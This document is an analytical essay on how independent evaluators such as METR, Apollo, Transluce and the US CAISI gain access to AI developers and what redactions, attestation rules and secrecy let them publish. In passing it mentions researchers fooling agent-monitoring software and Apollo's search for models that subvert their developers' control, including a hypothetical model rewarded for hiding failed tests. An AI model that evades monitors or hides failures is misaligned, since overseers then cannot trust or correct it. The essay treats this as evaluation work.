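In the larger study, METR estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This went much further than its earlier work at the company. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic earlier in 2026 testing the software that monitors Anthropic's AI agents, and managed to disable or fool it with modest effort. For the new study, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026),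 METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and went through internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mostly for analyzing the data.

Brinsa reports that METR got more access than it expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR saw test scores for unreleased models but didn't ask to try those models itself.

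METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Most, but not all, of the METR team held this view.

The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR compared how fast the scores had risen before and after October 2025:

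| Calculation | Later pace as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range under alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The confidence interval looks too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The alternatives, which assume different distributions of task difficulty, mostly fit the data about equally well. An unusually slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later pace look more impressive than it is.

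Inside access to the scores of unreleased models made it much harder to argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could make that argument.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and that other factors mattered more in late 2025. METR seems to have formed its own view rather than simply adopting its hosts' opinions. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work on average, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. It had also been skeptical of Anthropic's staff survey in May, though that survey supported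 a reassuring conclusion and the polls supported the opposite.

A further disclosure bears on METR's independence. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through the study, before METR had reached any conclusion. That is a pity, because this division is a good test of a company's stated priorities, and outsiders have few other ways to learn it. But readers at least know the check is missing. If Anthropic had been able to drop it silently, as companies could withdraw from the pilot, outsiders would not have known to ask about it.

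The other disclosure concerned a member of METR's team who had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. The disclosure goes beyond the AEF-1 standard. Declining the offer removes the most obvious reason for leniency, although the person may have been considering the job during some of the work.

### What Anthropic removed, and why

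METR says that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative for these conclusions". METR published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. The withheld material included key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

Readers can't see the details behind one of METR's central findings, that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) singles out this finding, which may be the most important in the assessment for anyone deciding how urgently to regulate AI.

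According to METR, Anthropic said the redactions were meant to keep confidential details from helping rival developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, conceded that the redactions would make METR's work harder for outsiders to verify, but said the missing details had commercial value and might help competitors move faster. Brinsa notes that METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it.

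The reason for the redactions is reasonable, since if AI is advancing dangerously fast, publishing a guide to advancing it faster would add to the danger. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same reason and, in this case, redact the same paragraphs. I don't think outsiders can tell which motive is behind the redactions, and perhaps Anthropic's staff can't either.

 

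The redactions mostly covered evidence of rapid progress and did not hide an unwelcome verdict. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the full case is stronger than the one it could publish.

### Which terms governed the November report

While the study was still going on, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". The team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic supplied them with equipment and workspace. Under this arrangement, Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions of sensitive material.

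These terms do not seem to have applied to METR's assessment, although it came out three weeks after they were announced. METR had started work two months before the announcement, and it describes a broader redaction right. It says Anthropic could redact *any* non-public information from both the assessment and the review of the August report. METR's right to tell readers about redactions came from the approach to risk assessment that it published on October 14.

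The heavy redactions in November therefore don't show that Anthropic broke its October promise, but the promise may not help much. Estimates of algorithmic progress are commercially sensitive under any definition, so even a narrow right to remove sensitive material could still cover most of the November redactions. The first reports written entirely under the new terms will be a better test of the promise.

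### Whether METR is a meaningful check

In September 2026, SE Gyges published "Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?" METR's record contains some evidence for both answers.

The May review is the best evidence that METR will criticize Anthropic in public. Three months after METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, Anthropic let METR in for eleven weeks, and then gave a METR team employee-like access. So Anthropic didn't respond to this criticism by withdrawing access. Other developers might not act the same way, since Anthropic had publicly committed to stronger outside assessment and would have looked bad if it had ended its best-known assessor's access.

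The November estimate is limited evidence of courage because it matched what Anthropic's leaders were already saying publicly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had named the acceleration of AI research as a leading concern in September, and McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. The claim that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold in July was more awkward because it cast doubt on Anthropic's own report.

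On the other side, METR has agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in all four reviews. We'd expect this if the risk really was low each time, but also if METR would always find a way to agree, and we can't distinguish the two until Anthropic calls a model safe when it isn't. Bot Mutiny also reports that METR acknowledges its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies. This puts real pressure on METR to hold back criticism, even if it has mostly resisted.

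Timing is a bigger weakness. The May review came about three months after the report it examined, and the November review about twelve weeks after the August one. By then, Anthropic had long since decided what to do with the models. Brinsa argues that when a model helps to build its successor, the delay between an internal advance and its disclosure becomes "the window in which oversight either happens or doesn't". Staff with continuous access might shorten the delay, but they couldn't stop a release.

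METR acts as a check on Anthropic in the way a good critic does. It has found real faults, reported them publicly, and got Anthropic to correct some of its claims. But it doesn't have a regulator's authority, however candid it is.

### Candid conclusions that readers can't check

METR became no less candid over these 13 months, but its work became harder for the public to verify. In March 2026, METR could say that the redacted text had little influence on its conclusions. In November, its criticism was at least as sharp, but most of its best evidence was missing.

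This probably reflects the kind of work METR was doing more than anyone's honesty. In the early reviews, METR assessed a document that Anthropic had published or was about to publish, so readers could check the criticism against the document. In the acceleration study, METR drew its own conclusions from internal data. An evaluator with deeper access will learn more that its host doesn't want published, and its conclusions will depend more on that information.

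Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026) that outside scientists will generally have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but shouldn't have to trust their judgment on hard scientific questions. They should be able to read the evidence and form their own view. Cotra thought METR had come fairly close to that standard in its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. The acceleration study fell well short, and METR conceded that the public had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

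People also repeat a study's conclusion more readily than its caveats. AP (2026) summarized the study by saying that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Anyone checking that figure has only the published benchmark analysis, which is compatible with a speedup factor anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9.

Cotra argues that published evidence makes it much harder for companies to get away with hiring overly friendly evaluators. Redactions remove that protection, and they also hurt candid evaluators, who can no longer prove they were candid. A friendlier team with the same eleven weeks inside Anthropic could have settled on 1.3, and nobody outside the company could have shown that the figure was wrong.

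## OpenAI's embedded assessors

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations whose staff would work with it as "embedded assessors". Two of them, Apollo Research and METR, had tested its models before. The other two were Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire, a company that specializes in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on what assessors can publish and how they can use what employees tell them. These rules matter about as much as the access does, because METR's acceleration study at Anthropic reached conclusions that readers couldn't check.

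### Four assignments

Apollo has the broadest question. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to subvert the methods used to align and control them or their successors. OpenAI's own description, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, turns this into four claims for Apollo to check:

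- training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers
- strong tests do not bring such behavior out
- models have not attempted it during internal use
- the reasoning behind it would be detectable

For the first stage, OpenAI promised access to selected models, including unreleased ones, and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. It also promised access to training data, monitoring records, and researchers who could explain them. Apollo plans two public reports.

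Agreeing on the four claims in advance doesn't guarantee OpenAI a favorable result, because any of them could turn out to be false. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends this design, but evaluators who follow it may never examine a danger that none of the claims covers.

METR will start with OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. METR will look for misaligned behavior in the run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. It can sample from the run's checkpoints and read the model's attempts and the monitoring records. METR sets its own priorities within that run and can change its experiments as it learns more. It had less freedom in the four-company pilot, where each question needed an obvious connection to misalignment.

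OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring. METR published an unfavorable review of that monitoring in October, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), but OpenAI still signed the November agreement.

According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will spend six weeks on site from early December, assessing OpenAI's alignment evaluations rather than its models. They will study how well the evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). They will have access to a handful of models with their raw chains of thought, including at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, as well as selected evaluations and many transcripts. Transluce can request more access, which OpenAI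 can grant or decline, and will publish which requests OpenAI declined. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends.

The two organizations plan to follow this with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details. Transluce will therefore probably write its first report while negotiating deeper access for the second, which gives it a reason to be gentle in the first.

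Goodfire's main audience, by contrast, is OpenAI's own researchers. It will analyze the internals of OpenAI's models to help monitor and debug training runs, though it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. That suggests Goodfire values its independence, but its work is still mainly for OpenAI. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer without telling the public much about how safe they are.

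| Assessor | Question | Duration or extent | Who sets priorities | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models covertly work against their developer, and would OpenAI notice? | Four months, six staff | Four claims fixed in advance | The public, through two reports |
| METR | What misaligned behavior occurred in training, and what did OpenAI miss? | One training run in the first phase | METR, within that run | OpenAI and the public |
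| Transluce | Do OpenAI's alignment tests catch bad behavior? | Six weeks | Transluce, within the material OpenAI grants | OpenAI and the public |
| Goodfire | What do model internals reveal about training? | A continuing collaboration | Agreed aims: monitoring, debugging and alignment | OpenAI's researchers |

### What OpenAI can remove or delay

OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can say how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

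Suppose Apollo reports that one set of training tasks rewarded a model for hiding its failed tests. OpenAI couldn't have that finding removed just because it was embarrassing, but it could ask Apollo to take out the description of the tasks, the number of models affected and the sample transcripts, since all of these are probably confidential. Apollo could still publish the finding, but without this evidence a skeptical reader would have little reason to believe it.

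As with Anthropic's redactions, outsiders couldn't tell whether the stated reason was the real one. Even so, the rule is better than the informal understanding METR relied on in June, because Apollo has announced it publicly and OpenAI would face some consequences for breaking it.

Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees the report before release and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can say publicly if these restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Under a stricter restriction, Transluce can't publish any results, good or bad, about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found that such a model deceived people far more often than the released ones, it would have to omit this from the public report. METR's pilot treated internal agents as a main source of risk, so the restriction covers some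 of the models the public has most reason to ask about.

The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about access and redactions. Someone outside OpenAI's management will therefore read them. But a committee faces less pressure to act on bad news when it knows the public hasn't read it.

OpenAI can also request delays. Its protocol calls for "responsible disclosure periods", a term from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw tell the company privately and give it time to fix it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's September principles for outside assessors already included time to fix findings before publication. A delay makes sense for a hole in a monitoring system, which an intruder or a misbehaving model might use, but less sense for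 a finding that bears on whether to release a model or start another training run.

### The attestation rule

Apollo can publish what OpenAI's employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information, meaning the company confirms it as an official statement, or if Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose an engineer correctly tells Apollo that a monitor was off for two days during a training run, and that nobody went back to check what the model did in that time. Apollo asks OpenAI to attest to this, and OpenAI declines. Apollo then looks for the gap in the monitoring records, but the records it can see cover a different run. Apollo can't publish the finding, even though it is true and bears directly on whether OpenAI would detect subversion.

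Apollo can say that OpenAI declined an attestation and explain how this limits its conclusions. In this case, it might write that it could not confirm continuous monitoring and was therefore less sure OpenAI would have noticed subversion. Readers would learn that something was missing without learning about the two days. They also couldn't tell whether OpenAI declined because the claim was false, impossible to verify, or true but embarrassing.

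The rule is defensible because employees misremember things and repeat rumors, and a report that relied on a remark over lunch could be unfair to the company. An attestation also puts OpenAI's name behind a statement, which makes it riskier for the company to mislead. But Apollo could attribute unreliable testimony to one employee and say that it had found no confirmation, as journalists do. Readers could then decide how much weight to give it.

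The rule suppresses more when Apollo has less access. If Apollo could read all the logs, it could check most of what it hears and would rarely need an attestation, but with only a few records it would need OpenAI's agreement for nearly everything. Cutting Apollo's access to documents would therefore also reduce what it can publish from interviews.

The rule may discourage employees as well. To request an attestation, Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it wants confirmed, and if only four people knew about the monitor, OpenAI could probably guess who talked. Employees whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance have even less privacy. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if one of them contacts an assessor, the assessor must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other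 employees and that it has a process for confirming things they learn informally. This works for employees who want to explain something technical but is of little use to those who want to report a manager.

### Altman's pledge of employee-like access

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" on September 12, after the Hugging Face attack and a similar promise by Anthropic. Critics compared the November agreements with this promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Those messages would show evaluators what employees worry about among themselves, including problems the evaluators hadn't thought to ask about.

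Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo said the pilot's terms fell below its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting what it had promised under the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz finds the claim about the Accord plausible but thinks OpenAI seems to be retreating from that stronger pledge. OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

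The critics are right that this isn't employee-like access. It's less clear that OpenAI has abandoned the pledge, because a company could sensibly start with short pilots and expand them later. The planned follow-up with Transluce is consistent with that approach.

The first reported change narrowed the assessment. In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said this mischaracterized the initial access OpenAI had intended, and that the company was disappointed by an "attempt to influence decision making" during continuing talks. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports both statements, along with a memo in which Nightingale judged the access insufficient to assess the claims assigned to Apollo.

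If Meinke is right, Apollo might be able to examine some training incentives but would have little basis for saying whether models attempt subversion during internal use. OpenAI could still grant more access, since Chen used the word "initial" and the talks hadn't ended.

Apollo's complaint is some evidence of candor, since Apollo risked annoying a company whose cooperation it needed for months. The complaint is weaker evidence of how Apollo would handle an alarming result, since Apollo was already asking publicly for more access. Still, Apollo had negotiated the right to explain its limits publicly, and it discussed them before its final report.

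### The dismissals and evaluators' sources

About six weeks before the agreements, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, in which Balesni was also involved. Wang had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough.

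OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken clear policies. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, and that the company didn't link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. In an internal memo, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI has not published the specific violations.

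Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR, and gave no details. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organizations, implying that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang said the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's safety leadership, says that she had received this access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and, when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, reported the mistake within minutes. The three also deny leaking a story about OpenAI's models to The Information.

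The accounts partly overlap. OpenAI told NPR that the mishandling of information went beyond the employees' work with an outside evaluation group (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). That suggests the work was at least part of the complaint. METR, which might know whether Korbak's messages were unusual, declined to comment. Without the messages and the policies, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI punished misconduct or cooperation with evaluators.

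Employees still at OpenAI may not be able to tell either, and their behavior depends on what they believe. If a man whose job was to talk to METR could lose that job over how he did it, a colleague without that assignment has good reason to say very little. Korbak and colleagues say the policies for the Hugging Face investigation were still being written while they worked on it. Even an employee who believes OpenAI's account might decide it is safest to repeat what the company has already put in writing.

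Evaluators would find it hard to detect that staff had stopped volunteering problems. They could hold the same number of interviews and get polite, accurate answers, but nobody would mention, for example, that a monitor had been off for two days. Their reports would become milder even if the evaluators were as candid as before.

The three asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organizations, and to follow through on Altman's pledge. The research leader wrote in a memo that the company "strongly" agreed with their recommendations. The November terms do give employees clearer rules. Employees on the approved list know they may talk to an assessor, and those who aren't on it know that OpenAI will be told before any such conversation starts.

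## Government testers in Britain and the United States

Government testers don't need developers' money, and their governments can pressure developers in ways that METR and Apollo can't. But developers in Britain and the United States provide unreleased models voluntarily, and the bills that would place US government evaluators inside AI companies have not become law. Government testers therefore have some of the same reasons as private ones to stay on good terms with developers. They also have political superiors who can tell them what to publish.

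Britain's AI Security Institute started slowly, and Google DeepMind gave it only minimal access in early 2024. The institute and its American counterpart later tested a model together before its release, when both still had "Safety" in their names. They have since worked on another joint exercise.

The American body belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and NIST calls it CAISSI in its newest announcements. MeriTalk reports that the center announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

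NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes generous access. CAISI can test models before and after release, developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. The agreements' stated purposes are to share information, encourage voluntary product improvements, and help the government understand AI capabilities and international competition, but the announcement doesn't mention a right to publish.

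Little of this work seems to be public. NIST's list of CAISI's publications and announcements has about twenty entries since 2024, many of them about methods, workshops or new partnerships. Since June 2025, the list has included evaluations of four Chinese releases: an early group of DeepSeek models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. The entries about American developers are mostly about agreements and joint work.

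In June 2026, the White House reportedly told CAISI to publish even less by pausing public reports on its model reviews while the administration carried out a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes this to a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources. Yet NIST's list includes CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, so either the pause was short or it didn't cover Chinese models.

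### What CAISI says about Chinese models

Like METR, CAISI can test DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models without permission because the companies publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Its reports on them are blunt. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind US models in performance, cost, security and adoption, and warned that their security flaws and censorship might pose risks to developers, consumers and US national security.

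NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published in May 2026, is drier and narrower, covering capability and cost but not censorship or safeguards. According to DeepSeek's own tests, V4 was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI rated it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CAISI reached this figure with a method from exam scoring. It treats each model as a student and each benchmark task as an exam question. Model *i* has an ability θ*ᵢ*, task *j* has a difficulty δ*ⱼ*, and the model's chance of solving the task is

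*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*)).

A model therefore has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 12.5 times V4's. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

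| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (software, not public) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract reasoning) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| FrontierScience (natural sciences) | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |

V4 beats Opus 4.6 in mathematics and on one of the two science benchmarks. It falls well behind on hacking, abstract reasoning and PortBench, a test that CAISI built. CAISI weights its five subject areas equally, and V4 took only one benchmark each in hacking and abstract reasoning, so those two weak results probably lower its overall score a good deal. CAISI also estimated the hacking score from a subset of the tasks. Another reasonable choice of tests could have produced a gap of less than eight months.

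Still, the evaluation doesn't seem designed to make DeepSeek look bad. CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones V4 failed. It reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a well-known science benchmark to check that it was running the model properly. It also found V4 cheaper than the most comparable US model on five of seven benchmarks, though in 2025 it had listed cost among DeepSeek's weaknesses.

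The public has no comparable set of reports on the American models that CAISI tested by agreement. The V4 report includes some unflattering scores for American models, but only for comparison with a Chinese model. The main difference is that most results from the agreements were never published, so we can't compare how gently CAISI words them.

### Why CAISI might treat them differently

The pattern is consistent with CAISI speaking freely only where it needs no permission, but CAISI's mandate would also explain it. The commerce secretary has made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research, and Trump's AI Action Plan tasks it with collaborating with leading American developers. An agency told to help American companies and keep track of Chinese ones would write differently about the two even if no developer could refuse it access to a model.

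National rivalry has the same effect. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House in June to ask that CAISI keep publishing. His office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) praises CAISI for publicizing DeepSeek's security flaws so that American businesses "can avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". A pre-release report on an American model's flaws would probably get less support in Washington.

Harsher findings about Chinese models could also reflect real differences in quality, since a candid evaluator will criticize V4 more than GPT-5.5 if V4 is worse. That would not explain why the findings about American models are missing.

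CAISI also has a good safety reason to publish more about open-weight models. If it finds a security hole in an unreleased model, it can tell the developer, which can fix the hole before anyone exploits it. Z.ai can't recall copies of GLM-5.3 that people have already downloaded, so users need the warning. This difference seems to me the best defense of CAISI's silence about specific flaws, but it is a weaker reason to withhold general results, because people can't learn to hack from something like GPT-5.5's score on a hacking benchmark, which CAISI published.

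A fairer comparison would use open-weight models from American companies, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, which CAISI can also test without permission. If CAISI examined these as publicly and critically as it does DeepSeek's, the need for permission would be a more likely reason for its silence about other American models. If it didn't, mandate or rivalry would be more likely. The existing reports don't show which cause is right, so they are weak evidence that access has softened CAISI's findings. The reported pause is better evidence of pressure from CAISI's own government, which ordered it, rather than from a developer.

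### The White House framework

The order that prompted the pause, signed by Trump on June 2, 2026, moved much of the testing toward the security agencies. According to Budd's letter, the order required the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers.

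Under the order, the government also asks developers for up to 30 days of access to their most capable models before other "trusted partners" get them. Mondaq notes that the order doesn't require companies to submit models or authorize mandatory licensing. The administration finished a framework for these reviews at the start of August and decided not to publish it.

The administration practiced selective disclosure when it showed its rules to chosen companies, and it does so again when it approves which organizations can use a new model before everyone else.

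OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft of the rules. On August 4, White House staff went through the finished version with a larger group that also included Meta and Nvidia, according to Fortune (2026). The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* reports that the administration largely left out smaller and open-source developers. Companies without an invitation had to rely on leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework limits employees' access to models during the 30-day review and requires secure storage and detailed logs of who uses the models. Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review.

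Much less is known about the trusted partners. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes confusion about the program outside the administration. The best clue is an index of 30 records that the government refused to release, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes. Twenty-eight of the records are messages to AI labs, dated June 25 to September 17, that identify partners cleared for early access to a model. The government says it derived the names from confidential customer lists, so developers apparently submit lists of their customers and the government decides which of them get early access.

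Something similar happened before the framework existed. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that in late June, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI initially released its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organizations.

If independent evaluators need a place on such a list, they may have to please both the developer and the White House. An evaluator that embarrassed either could lose its place, and nobody else would notice, because the list is secret. There is no sign that this has happened.

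Britain's institute could have the same problem, since it wants to test American models. Axios reported in August that it was unclear whether any foreign governments would qualify as trusted partners. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unresolved whether the framework rules out sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a developer willing to work with the institute might have to turn it away.

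### The dispute over secrecy

More than 25 organizations from the left and right wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. Fortune reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the secrecy "baffling". The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's case that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release their models and which customers get them, without oversight from Congress or the public. The plaintiff's description is stronger than the order's voluntary wording, but the GPT-5.6 release gives it some support.

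The administration has changed its explanation. In August, according to The Next Web, the tests and the threshold for covering a model were classified but the framework itself was not. An official said of unclassified material, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". By October 30, the government was withholding the seven-page framework partly on national security grounds, under an exemption meant for properly classified information. It said disclosure could cause "grave damage". Officials may have classified the framework in the meantime, or it may contain classified passages, but the government also says it can't release any part of the records separately.

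The government has a much stronger case for hiding test questions and results than for hiding the threshold. Developers could train their models on public test questions, and attackers might learn from published results. But the government shares the threshold "as appropriate" with developers, who are the ones who could design a model to stay just under it. Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, argues for targeted restrictions on dangerous details and sees no justification for hiding the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging it.

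The government cites confidential business information in withholding the partners' names, and companies do have a commercial reason to keep their customer lists private. Business confidentiality doesn't explain hiding the framework. The companies that have read it may benefit if smaller rivals can't read it, though I know of no evidence that they asked for this.

Londoño, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, also argues that a framework this opaque is worse than none. That goes too far, because a secret review could still find a dangerous flaw and get it fixed. But Londoño is right that secret reviews can't do much for public trust. When a model comes out after one, outsiders can't tell whether it passed, the company fixed something, or officials overlooked a problem. They may also suspect favoritism.

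The lawsuit has produced little so far. In mid-September the government released 132 pages of records, but Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly". Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to a few categories, including the framework's text, trusted partners and legal basis. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government declined to produce the key documents despite a September agreement with the group. The government withheld all 60 pages it had found, including a draft executive order it cited as the record of its legal authority. As of early December 2026, the administration does not appear to have published the framework.

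## Stock analysts before 2000: optimism in return for access

Outsiders can rarely find out whether METR or CAISI judged an AI model too favorably, but researchers can compare stock analysts' old forecasts with the earnings companies later reported. They have done this for large numbers of forecasts from before Regulation FD took effect in October 2000, to learn whether analysts gave optimistic forecasts in exchange for private information from managers.

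### What analysts did, and why they needed managers

A sell-side analyst works for a brokerage and typically follows about a dozen companies. The analyst forecasts their earnings per share (profit divided by number of shares) and advises investors to buy, hold or sell each stock. *The Problems with Analysts* (Choi, 2007) explains that this research is hard to sell because buyers can pass it on and it loses its trading value as more people learn it. Brokerages therefore gave most of it away. They covered the cost from trading commissions until the US deregulated commissions in 1975, and then relied increasingly on investment banking, the business of helping companies issue shares.

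Investors took the research seriously. Choi cites Womack's study of 14 leading brokerages, in which stocks rose about 3.0% when an analyst moved them into the top rating category and fell about 4.7% when an analyst moved them into the bottom one. But in a sample of more than 360,000 recommendations from 1985 to 1996, 47.1% were to buy and only 5.7% were to sell.

Much of what analysts needed to know wasn't public. Managers knew how the current quarter was going, but annual reports described past results. *The financial analyst forecasting literature* (Ramnath, Rock and Shane, 2008) summarizes a study of analysts' reports from the late 1980s and early 1990s, which found that analysts relied heavily on management for information beyond the annual report. Managers could give that information to a few analysts in a private talk or a closed conference call. A hint that profits would fall a few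 cents short could make an otherwise average forecast the most accurate on Wall Street, and analysts with accurate forecasts were more likely to keep their jobs.

### How researchers measure optimism

Forecast optimism is the forecast minus the earnings the company later reports. An analyst who predicts $1.10 per share for a company that earns $1.00 is 10 cents too optimistic. Researchers often divide this difference by the share price to compare companies, and then take an average.

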